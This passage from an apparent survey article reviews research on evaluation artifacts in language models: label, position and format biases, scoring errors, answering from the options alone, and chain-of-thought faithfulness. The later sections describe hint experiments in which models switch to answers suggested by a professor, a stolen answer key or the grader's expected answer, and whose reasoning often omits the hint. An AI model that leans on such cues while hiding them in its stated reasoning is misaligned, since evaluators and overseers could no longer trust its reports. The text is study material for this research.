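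| **Scoring error:** the answer is right, but the scoring program fails to recognise it | The model writes "fifty years" and the answer key has "50 years" | The difference disappears when someone reads the full answers |

Several of these can affect the same test, and a stored preference can combine with one that the demonstrations create.

### How the order of the examples can decide the answer

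*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four film reviews as demonstrations. Changing only their order could move its accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. In a prompt with two demonstrations, swapping them lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

Zhao and colleagues trace this instability to three biases. Majority-label bias favours the answer that occurs most often among the demonstrations, and recency bias favours answers near the end of the prompt. Recency bias can outweigh majority-label bias: when the prompt showed three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. Common-token bias favours words that were frequent in pre-training. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally common topics without any demonstrations, it chose "book" eleven times as often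 as "artist".

Models learn common-token bias in training, whereas majority-label and recency bias depend on the demonstrations in the prompt. A different set of demonstrations can reverse the direction of those two biases.

The biases usually shift the model's probabilities in the same direction on every item, so a single correction can deal with all of them. Zhao and colleagues replace the test item with a text that has no content, such as "N/A", and see which answer the model prefers. With one pair of demonstrations, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. If $p(y)$ is the probability of label $y$ for a real item and $p_{\text{cf}}(y)$ is its probability for the content-free text, the calibrated answer is the label with the highest value of

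$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{cf}}(y)}$$

Suppose the model gives a review a 58% probability of being positive and 42% of being negative. Its uncalibrated answer is "positive". Calibration gives $0.58/0.618 = 0.94$ for "positive" and $0.42/0.382 = 1.10$ for "negative", so the answer becomes "negative". With two labels, this is the same as raising the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. The centred accuracy that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used makes a similar correction, but estimates the preference from real items.

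For another film-review prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that raising the threshold from the usual 50% to 68% would have given 94% accuracy. The model had separated good reviews from bad ones, but its score at the 50% threshold didn't reflect this. With eight demonstrations, calibration raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on film reviews from 54.0% to 82.0%. The largest GPT-3 model already averaged 95.6% on the same task, and its accuracy after calibration was 95.3%.

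The result of calibration depends on the content-free text, since even a text that seems empty can favour one of the labels. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 79.4% with "the man." as the content-free text and 69.1% with "the".

### Words that come with the subject

A preference can also come from the subject matter of a test. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, distinguish three sources of label bias:

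- Vanilla-label bias is a preference for certain label names whatever the context, and includes common-token bias.
- Context-label bias comes from the prompt, including its template and the choice and order of its demonstrations.
- Domain-label bias comes from the vocabulary of the texts that the model has to classify.

Fei and colleagues show domain-label bias with a set of tweets that a model has to label "hate" or "neutral". GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had no preference when they gave it random English words. When they drew the random words from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. Jumbled words make no statement, hateful or otherwise, so the model must have been responding to the vocabulary. To measure the effect, they compare the two sets of probabilities:

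$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|P(y \mid \text{English words}) - P(y \mid \text{words from the test})\right|$$

For the tweets, this is about $\frac{1}{2}(0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45$. Calibrating with "N/A" cannot remove this bias, because "N/A" contains none of the words that cause it. Fei and colleagues instead average the model's probabilities over 20 random texts made of words from the test, then divide the model's probabilities for each input by that average. The table gives macro-F1 scores for three tweet-classification tasks with a large domain-label bias. Macro-F1 is an accuracy-like measure out of 100 that gives each label equal weight.

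| Model and demonstrations | No calibration | Calibration with content-free text | Calibration with words from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, eight | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, none | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3, eight | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

Without demonstrations, the older calibration did a lot of harm. More demonstrations did not remove the bias, and neither did larger models.

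Calibration assumes that the model should have no overall preference between labels. This suits the hate-speech test, where the two labels are nearly balanced. If most of the tweets were hateful, a preference for "hate" would be partly justified, and removing it could lower accuracy. The preference is also harder to estimate for some tasks. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that both kinds of calibration have difficulty with items of several sentences when their estimate of the preference is inaccurate.

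### Moving the right answer to another letter

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions. One experiment used MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. They moved every right answer to the same letter without changing the text of the questions or answers. The prompts contained no demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

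| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama-30B scored below gpt-3.5-turbo when the answer options were in their original order, but above it when the right answer was always A. On a sample where each letter was the right answer equally often, llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8% of the time.

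A model might prefer the letter A itself or whichever option comes first. To separate these preferences, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option. They also removed the letters and had the model give the text of its answer. They measured the bias by how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. This suggests that the letters are the main cause of the bias. Telling the model to consider the options without bias did not reduce the standard deviation, which was 6.1 points.

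The result is less clear for other models. Without letters, llama-30B still had a pronounced bias, and the bias of llama-2-70B increased slightly on MMLU. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues also changed the scoring method when they removed the letters. They compared the probabilities of whole answer texts, adjusted for length, instead of the probabilities of A, B, C and D. The new scoring method could explain some of the change in bias.

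Models in the same family, trained on the same data, did not consistently prefer the same letters, so letter frequency in the training data cannot fully explain the preference. The preference also depended on the prompt, as Llama-30B avoided C when given no demonstrations but favoured it when given five.

Zheng and colleagues remove the preference by rotating the answer texts so that each appears once under every letter. Over a full rotation, every letter gets the same set of texts, so any remaining difference between the letters reflects the model's preference. For a question with $n$ options, they estimate the preference for letter $d_i$ as

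$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid \text{rotation } r)\right)$$

where softmax turns the averages into probabilities that add up to one. They do this for a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and divide the model's probabilities on the remaining questions by the average preference. The shortcut to a cheap estimate works only if the model's preference is similar from one question to the next, which it generally was.

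### Colons, capitals and spaces

Zheng and colleagues changed the position of the right answer. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the prompt's layout. They varied the separators, the spacing, the capitalization of field names such as "Passage" and the numbering style, but kept the content and order of the prompt the same, including its demonstrations. Such changes can hardly alter the task, so the likely explanation for any change in score is a stored preference or a scoring error.

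Sclar and colleagues tried ten prompt formats on each of 53 tasks and calculated the spread, which is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76. In one example, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. With 320 formats per task, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2. Adding formats can widen the spread but cannot narrow it, so figures from ten formats and from 320 are not directly comparable.

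Changing the format could also change which of two models scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points with a different format.

The effects followed no simple pattern. Sclar and colleagues changed one detail of a format and then another. Accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three scores were in random order. Formats that suited one model did not necessarily suit another. This makes it unlikely that the models had learned some general rule about colons or capitals.

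Some of the sensitivity also came from the scoring method. Sclar and colleagues mostly used probability ranking, which takes the valid answer with the highest probability. They also tried exact prefix matching, which checks whether the model's output begins with the expected answer. A single small change in format moved accuracy by at least five points in 11% of cases with probability ranking and in 24% with prefix matching.

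### Scoring errors that look like sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (LLaMA-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash), all tuned to follow instructions. The multiple-choice benchmarks were ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA (both school science) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The others were NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH (mathematics problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

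Each benchmark had 12 templates. For the multiple-choice questions, the templates differed in whether they labeled the options with letters or numbers and in how they asked for the answer. One told the model to reply with "I have chosen option [choice]".

Hua and colleagues first scored the answers by conventional methods. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities that the open models gave to the answer options. This can go wrong when a template asks for a whole sentence, because a model about to write "I have chosen option B" gives most of its probability to "I" as the next word. The method then compares options that the model was unlikely to produce at that point. For NarrativeQA, they counted the words that an answer shared with the reference, so "Fifty years" got half marks when the reference was "50 years". For MATH, a program extracted the final answer and checked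 whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct one.

They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's full response, and had it judge whether the response matched the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under probability scoring ranged from 25%, the same as guessing, to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with probability scoring and about half a point with the judge.

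Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. For $K$ models whose positions in two rankings differ by $d_k$, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the models rank in the same order under both templates, and a value near 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates.

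| Benchmark | Models compared | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Four open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Four open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | LLaMA-3.1 and three commercial models | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | All seven | not available | 0.81 |

(The text of the paper gives the NarrativeQA figure for conventional scoring as 0.40.)

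When Hua and colleagues include the commercial models, the judge's correlation on GPQA rises from 0.50 to 0.90. The correlation can rise even if the order of the four open models is no more stable, because swapping two neighbouring models lowers it by 0.2 in a ranking of four but by less than 0.04 in a ranking of seven. Adding stronger models that always come out on top also makes the rankings more alike.

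Stable scores do not require a language model as judge. On MATH, a program that recognises equivalent answers gave scores that were just as stable.

Hua and colleagues found the same effect in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised the average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Scoring problems may therefore have inflated some earlier estimates of sensitivity, including those of Sclar and colleagues, who also tested Llama-2 models. But their prompts included demonstrations of what an answer should look like, so the correction to their estimates may be a different size.

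### How far the judge can settle the matter

The judge sees the correct answer, which makes grading easier but could also lead it to read that answer into a vague response. To check this, Hua and colleagues had three students rate 600 answers for each benchmark, from 50 questions under all 12 templates. Agreement between the students' majority verdict and the judge, corrected for chance, was at least 0.97 on the three multiple-choice benchmarks and 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where 1 is perfect agreement. The students also saw the correct answer, so they could have been lenient in the same way. This matters little for four-option questions but more for free-form answers about a story.

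A judge model can add some variation to the scores. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

The students' ratings also show how often a question received the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. Hua and colleagues used answers from Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1-mini for the others.

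| Benchmark | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| MATH | 68% |
| SimpleQA | 88% |

Hua and colleagues conclude from these ratings that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct. This fits ARC-Challenge but not GPQA, where nearly half of the questions went from right to wrong under at least one change of template. The true rate of changed answers could be even higher, because switching from one wrong answer to another leaves the rating unchanged.

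A stable average can hide such changes. Suppose a model answers questions 1–40 of a 100-question test correctly with one template, and questions 21–60 with another. It scores 40% both times, but the verdicts differ on 40 questions. On GPQA, the changes likely occurred because Gemma-2 often did not know the answer, and a small change in wording was enough to change its guess. The 52% is a rough estimate because it comes from one model and only 50 questions.

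The 12 templates also kept the options in the same order, so the results do not contradict Zheng and colleagues' findings about moving the right answer to a different position. Errors in interpreting long responses cannot easily explain those findings, at least for gpt-3.5-turbo, which the team scored by its first output token.

### Questions without a right answer

A changed answer means something different when a question has no right answer. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared factual questions with questions about opinions and values. They tested instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on three factual datasets (MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench) and three datasets about opinions and values (the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey).

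For each question and each type of change, consistency was the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most frequent answer. A consistency of 1 means that the answer never changed.

| Type of change | Factual questions | Opinion and value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
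| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| **Average** | **0.849** | **0.787** |

The figures for option order are hard to interpret. If a model chooses "agree" every time, its letter changes when "agree" moves from A to D, even though its answer is the same. When Kamal and colleagues replaced letters with other symbols, they matched each symbol to its original letter, but they do not describe a similar step for opinion questions with reordered options. If they compared only the letters, the low consistency would be partly a scoring error.

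Leaving out option order raises the averages to 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for opinion questions, and shrinks the gap from about six points to under five. The measure also treats a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as no smaller than a complete reversal, which could make opinions look less stable than they are.

Kamal and colleagues suggest that models treat details of wording and layout as evidence about how to respond. A model given a paraphrase may therefore be answering a slightly different question, and without an answer key, nothing shows which response was intended. Near-synonyms caused almost no difference between the two kinds of question, and only option order caused a larger difference than format. Since a new separator or wrapper does not change what a survey item means, a changed task cannot explain the whole gap. Whatever the explanation, one answer to one prompt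 is poor evidence of a model's political or moral views.

### Changes that the final answer does not reveal

Two prompts can lead to the same answer while individual words affect it differently. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured this in 50 open models. They hid different combinations of words in a question and recorded $v$, the log-odds that the model gave to the correct answer. From these values they calculated how much a group of words contributes jointly, beyond what its parts contribute. For the phrase "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, the interaction is

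$$I = v(\text{both words}) - v(\text{green only}) - v(\text{hand only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

If the four values were 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the interaction would be 1.6, so most of the effect would come from the two words appearing together.

Qin and colleagues then changed minor details of the template, such as letter case and separators, and compared each sufficiently large interaction before and after. They divided the size of the change by the average size of the two values, which gives a relative change from 0 (no change) to 2. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell from 0.6242 to 0.6076, a relative change of 0.03. The interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.5175 to −0.0594, a relative change of 2.

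The 50 models' averages ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. In the examples that Qin and colleagues examined, 60–80% of the large interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Sensitivity was lower in larger models, in instruction-tuned models and in prompts with demonstrations. It was higher in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. The reductions are compatible with Sclar and colleagues' earlier finding that size, tuning and demonstrations did not eliminate sensitivity.

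Qin and colleagues describe interactions as the model's internal logic, but they calculate them from the model's outputs, not its activations. The interactions add up to the model's output by definition, so this match is not evidence that the model reasons in these steps. Hiding words also produces broken sentences, and a model may behave unusually on them.

Interactions among many words were found to be the least stable, but some of that instability could come from the arithmetic. An interaction among $k$ words combines $2^k$ outputs. If each output shifted independently by a small amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, the interaction would shift by about $2^{k/2}\sigma$, which is $2\sigma$ for two words and $16\sigma$ for eight. The measure may still help to find questions on which a model's answer is close to changing, but an unstable interaction is not in itself a wrong answer or a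 shortcut.

### Which kinds of sensitivity are shortcuts?

A shortcut needs a cue that correlates with the right answers. A template is the same for every item in a test, so a model cannot use a colon in it to work out which items have the answer "positive". Format sensitivity alone is therefore not a shortcut, but a format can determine whether a model applies a shortcut it already has. A possible example is that Długosz and colleagues found gaps with GSM8K's standard demonstrations but often not with reworded ones.

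A preference for one answer becomes a shortcut when the answer key favours that answer. Llama-30B's score rose 15 points when every right answer was A, with no increase in the model's knowledge of the questions, and fell 12 points when every right answer was D. In a balanced test, the same preference mostly causes errors, so "label bias" is a better name for it. The preference is training-induced if it appears without demonstrations, and prompt-based if the labels in the demonstrations cause it.

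Domain-label bias can become a shortcut in a similar way. In a test made up only of tweets, a link between the vocabulary of tweets and "hate" pushes every prediction toward "hate". In a test that mixed hateful tweets with neutral news reports, the same link would be a training-induced shortcut, because it would give many right answers but make the model fail on neutral tweets.

Unstable guessing is enough to explain why Gemma-2's answers on GPQA changed, so the changes do not show that it followed any cue. A model is also not taking a shortcut when it responds reasonably to a changed question, or when it answers correctly and a scoring program rejects the answer, which is an error in the evaluation.

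## Can a model find a shortcut by reasoning, and does its stated reasoning show it?

A model that never sees a multiple-choice question can work out which option is probably right from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. The model might choose the can because it is the only drink. It might also notice that the other three do not break down, guess that the question was about recycling, and answer that question.

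Neither route needs a stored link between soda cans and right answers, or demonstrations that supply one. The model applies general habits from training, such as looking for the odd one out, to options it may never have seen together. A reasoning model can search for a cue in the text it writes before it answers, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace. An evaluator may also be able to tell from this text which cue the model used.

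### How much the options give away

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answers on several benchmarks from the options alone, with the questions hidden. They trained it on each benchmark's training set, or on half of the test items where there was none, and tested it on the rest. The method adapts the hypothesis-only classifiers used in NLI to multiple choice.

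The last column of the table corrects for guessing. It gives the share of items a model would have to know to reach the same score if it guessed at the rest. For a score $a$ and a guessing rate $c$, that share is $(a - c)/(1 - c)$.

| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | Options only, after fine-tuning (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose how a short text continues) | 25 | 87 | 83 |
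| GoldenSwag (a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag) | 25 | 93 | 91 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with more options) | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |

Repairing a benchmark did not reliably reduce shortcuts. Without the question, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, as intended, but the fine-tuned model does better. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, including extra wrong ones written by GPT-4 Turbo. These added options seem easier to tell from the right answer than the original wrong options.

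These figures measure how much the tests' options reveal about the answers. When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B with the options from MMLU-Pro, it scored 23% without fine-tuning and 41% after it. The other 18 points came from regularities it learned from MMLU-Pro's own items, which a model without that training may never use. A better classifier might find more regularities, so each score is a lower bound.

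For two options in random order, the bound has an exact form. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between pairs with the right answer first and pairs with it second. It is 0 if nothing distinguishes the two arrangements and 1 if something always does. No classifier can then beat an accuracy of

$$\frac{1 + D}{2}$$

so a score of 83% on TruthfulQA v2 means that $D$ is at least about 0.66. This says a lot about how different the right and wrong answers look. It doesn't say whether a model that can read the question pays any attention to the difference, and Chandak and colleagues accept that models need not do so.

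Their remedy is to remove the options, have the model write its own answer, and use a second model to check whether it matches the reference answer. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, they compared Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice results with a strict check of its free answers. Agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and in 85% of the errors, multiple choice had wrongly given the model credit. The disagreement could come from shortcuts, or from the model testing each option against the problem, which is easier than finding the answer but still requires mathematics.

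### What models do with the options alone

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models without fine-tuning them. They gave the models only the answer options for 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with no demonstrations, and told them to use "any strategy necessary". All 12 did clearly better than guessing. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%.

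This number describes a model, because it depends on what the model already knows and how it uses that knowledge. It also depends somewhat on the instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini scored slightly lower with a more standard prompt, mostly because they declined to answer more often.

Reasoning did not reliably raise accuracy, especially when the models saw only the options. Each model answered once directly and once after reasoning, which gave 36 comparisons across the three benchmarks. Reasoning raised accuracy in 25 of them when the question was present (the paper's introduction says 27) and in 15 when only the options were shown. Setting GPT-5 Mini to reason for longer produced longer traces but only slightly better scores. When answering directly on SuperGPQA, three models scored nearly as well without the question as with it. Reasoning widened that gap, so it seems to have made these models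 use the question more.

To find out how the models chose, the researchers classified 180 traces written by three strong models on ARC. In some traces, the model recalled facts about the options or ruled out false options. In others, it named a property that several options shared, or guessed the missing question and answered it. In a smaller number, it used a shallow cue, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where it chose the right option and 9% of the cases where it chose a wrong one.

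The contrast suggests that guessing the question well leads to the right answer, but there are two other possible explanations. A model might choose an option first and then write a question to fit it, or it might remember the item, since ARC has been public since 2018. None of the guesses repeated the original wording, but Balepur, Desai and Rudinger say they cannot rule out leakage.

They also checked whether the traces could be trusted. GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time. This shows that the trace and answer usually agree, but it doesn't show that one caused the other. They also altered the options of 42 questions, for example by duplicating the right answer or replacing it with nonsense. The three models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. But a duplicated option is easy to notice, and a model that mentions it might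 still leave out a subtler cue.

One case gives firmer evidence because it doesn't rest on the reasoning trace alone. The question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only the options, it chose the engine as the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer. This time Gemini chose the glass bottle as the odd one out, so it answered the question incorrectly.

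### When guessing the question is a shortcut

The odd-one-out rule is clearly a shortcut. Guessing the question from the options is harder to classify, because a model needs to know something about recycling to infer that the soda can answers a question about it. If the test is meant to measure that knowledge, the model has shown some of it. But the model would also choose the can if the real question were "Which of these treats an illness?", because guessing fails when the options suggest a different question from the one asked. Guessing is therefore a shortcut on a test of whether a model reads and follows the question.

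In an ordinary test, the model sees the question, so it has no reason to guess it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read reasoning traces for the same items with the question included and found no guesses about what the question was. The traces did contain shallow remarks, but usually after the model had already solved the problem.

*BenchMarker* uses this distinction to measure how common shortcut items are. Three models see only the answer options, choose an answer and guess the question. The toolkit flags an item if the majority answer is right and the guessed question does not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of the items correctly without the question, but only 6% met both conditions. The toolkit flagged 12% of items in MMLU, 31% in HellaSwag and 34% in GoldenSwag.

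Both conditions can mislead. A model that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time and will seldom guess the question, so an item can be flagged by luck. The 12% flagged in MMLU is therefore poor evidence that 12% of its items contain a usable cue. The same figure for MMLU-Pro is slightly stronger evidence, because a random choice among ten options is right 10% of the time. Conversely, a model that has memorised an item can reproduce its question, and the toolkit would then count the item as harmless. This could matter for TruthfulQA, since the same audit found 47% of its items online.

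The audit also gave ten models the full questions. Averaged over the 12 benchmarks, they scored 73% on flagged items and 77% on the others, and removing the flagged items did not change the models' ranking. If the models had relied heavily on these cues in normal testing, they should have scored higher on the flagged items than on the others. The flagged items may be harder for other reasons, but these results give no evidence that such cues inflate strong models' scores by much.

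### Putting the answer in the prompt

With the options alone, an evaluator has to infer from the trace which cue a model used. Researchers can avoid this by planting a cue of their own. They ask a question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". They keep the questions on which the model changes its answer to the hinted option, and then check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint:

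$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hinted option}}$$

If 20 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in five of those 20, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. Not every switch is due to the hint, however. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models changed 1–5% of their answers through randomness or general sensitivity to the prompt, while the hints changed 10–30% of most reasoning models' answers. Some traces that don't mention the hint may therefore come from questions where it had no effect.

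Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the demonstrations were multiple-choice questions with the right answer always in the same position, such as A. The position becomes a prompt-based shortcut, much like a trigger word. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the favoured position on the test question and explained the choice with arguments about its content. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that the explanations never mentioned the pattern and that biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

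### Do reasoning models mention the hint?

The models in that study wrote out their steps only because the prompt asked them to. Chua and Evans compared three models trained to reason with seven that were not. A second model judged the traces and counted a trace as an acknowledgement only if it described the hint's influence, not if it just repeated the hint. The table gives acknowledgement rates in percent.

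| Hint | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| A black square beside the right answer in every demonstration | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| An answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", hardly any model attributed its change of answer to the question.

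In the black-square example, a model found a shortcut by reasoning. Every right answer in the demonstrations had a black square beside it. One option in the test question also had a square, but that option could be wrong. In one reasoning trace, Gemini described the pattern and followed it "even though my calculation shows (A) is correct". The shortcut is still prompt-based, because the pattern came from the demonstrations.

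Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint and found lower rates of acknowledgement, about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models more explicit versions of the same six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% in the earlier study. Young suggests that the difference is due to the plainer hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement and a possible update to the model.

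Results depend heavily on the scoring standard. Young scored the same 10,276 switched answers in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a procedure accepted certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Phrases, then panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
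| "In a previous conversation, you answered this exact question" | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer the grading program expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer from a stolen answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| **All switched answers** | **69.7** | **82.6** |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of these cases Claude did not find that the reasoning relied on the professor's view. The totals also depend on the mix of hints, because the stolen answer key and the grading program changed the most answers and were also the hints that models acknowledged most often. If every kind of hint counted equally, Claude's 69.7% would fall to 63.3%.

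The result also depends on which text an evaluator reads. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but in 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a final answer to a multiple-choice question is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

Most shortcuts on a real benchmark lead to right answers, so tests using hints that point to wrong answers may be a poor guide to how often models mention such shortcuts. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, models will be least likely to mention the shortcuts that raise their scores.

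### Can reasoning be faithful without naming the hint?

Many researchers call a reasoning trace unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such a trace may only be incomplete, because a model computes an answer through many processes at once and a short text has to leave most of them out. By the usual definition, the reasoning was unfaithful for at least 80% of the answers that hints changed in their three small models. They then examined the same answers in other ways.

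One test replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had affected it. The answer changed in more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one setting. Another test trained the model to forget single reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed. For one Llama model, forgetting a single step changed the answer in at least half of the testable traces.

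Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 responses to each question. If $n$ of these switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of the $n$ mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen responses mentions it is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The average for Gemma-3-4B rose to almost 0.9 at $k = 16$ for the professor's opinion. The average stayed nearly flat in the small models for black squares and metadata. The paper concludes that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

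The measure gives less support to this conclusion than it seems to. It can never fall as $k$ grows, so a rising curve is not evidence by itself. If 16 of 128 responses to a question mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among 16 responses is about 0.9, even though seven out of eight responses don't mention it and a user normally sees only one. The flat curves could mean that almost no response mentions those hints.

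Their analysis of cause and effect is more informative. A hint can act on the answer directly or by changing the reasoning, which then changes the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) draws the same two paths and treats the direct one as the mark of unfaithful reasoning. To separate them, Zaman and Srivastava mix prompts and traces. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given a prompt $x$ and a trace $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the prompt with the hint and the trace written in response to it. Averaged over questions, the two effects are

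$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

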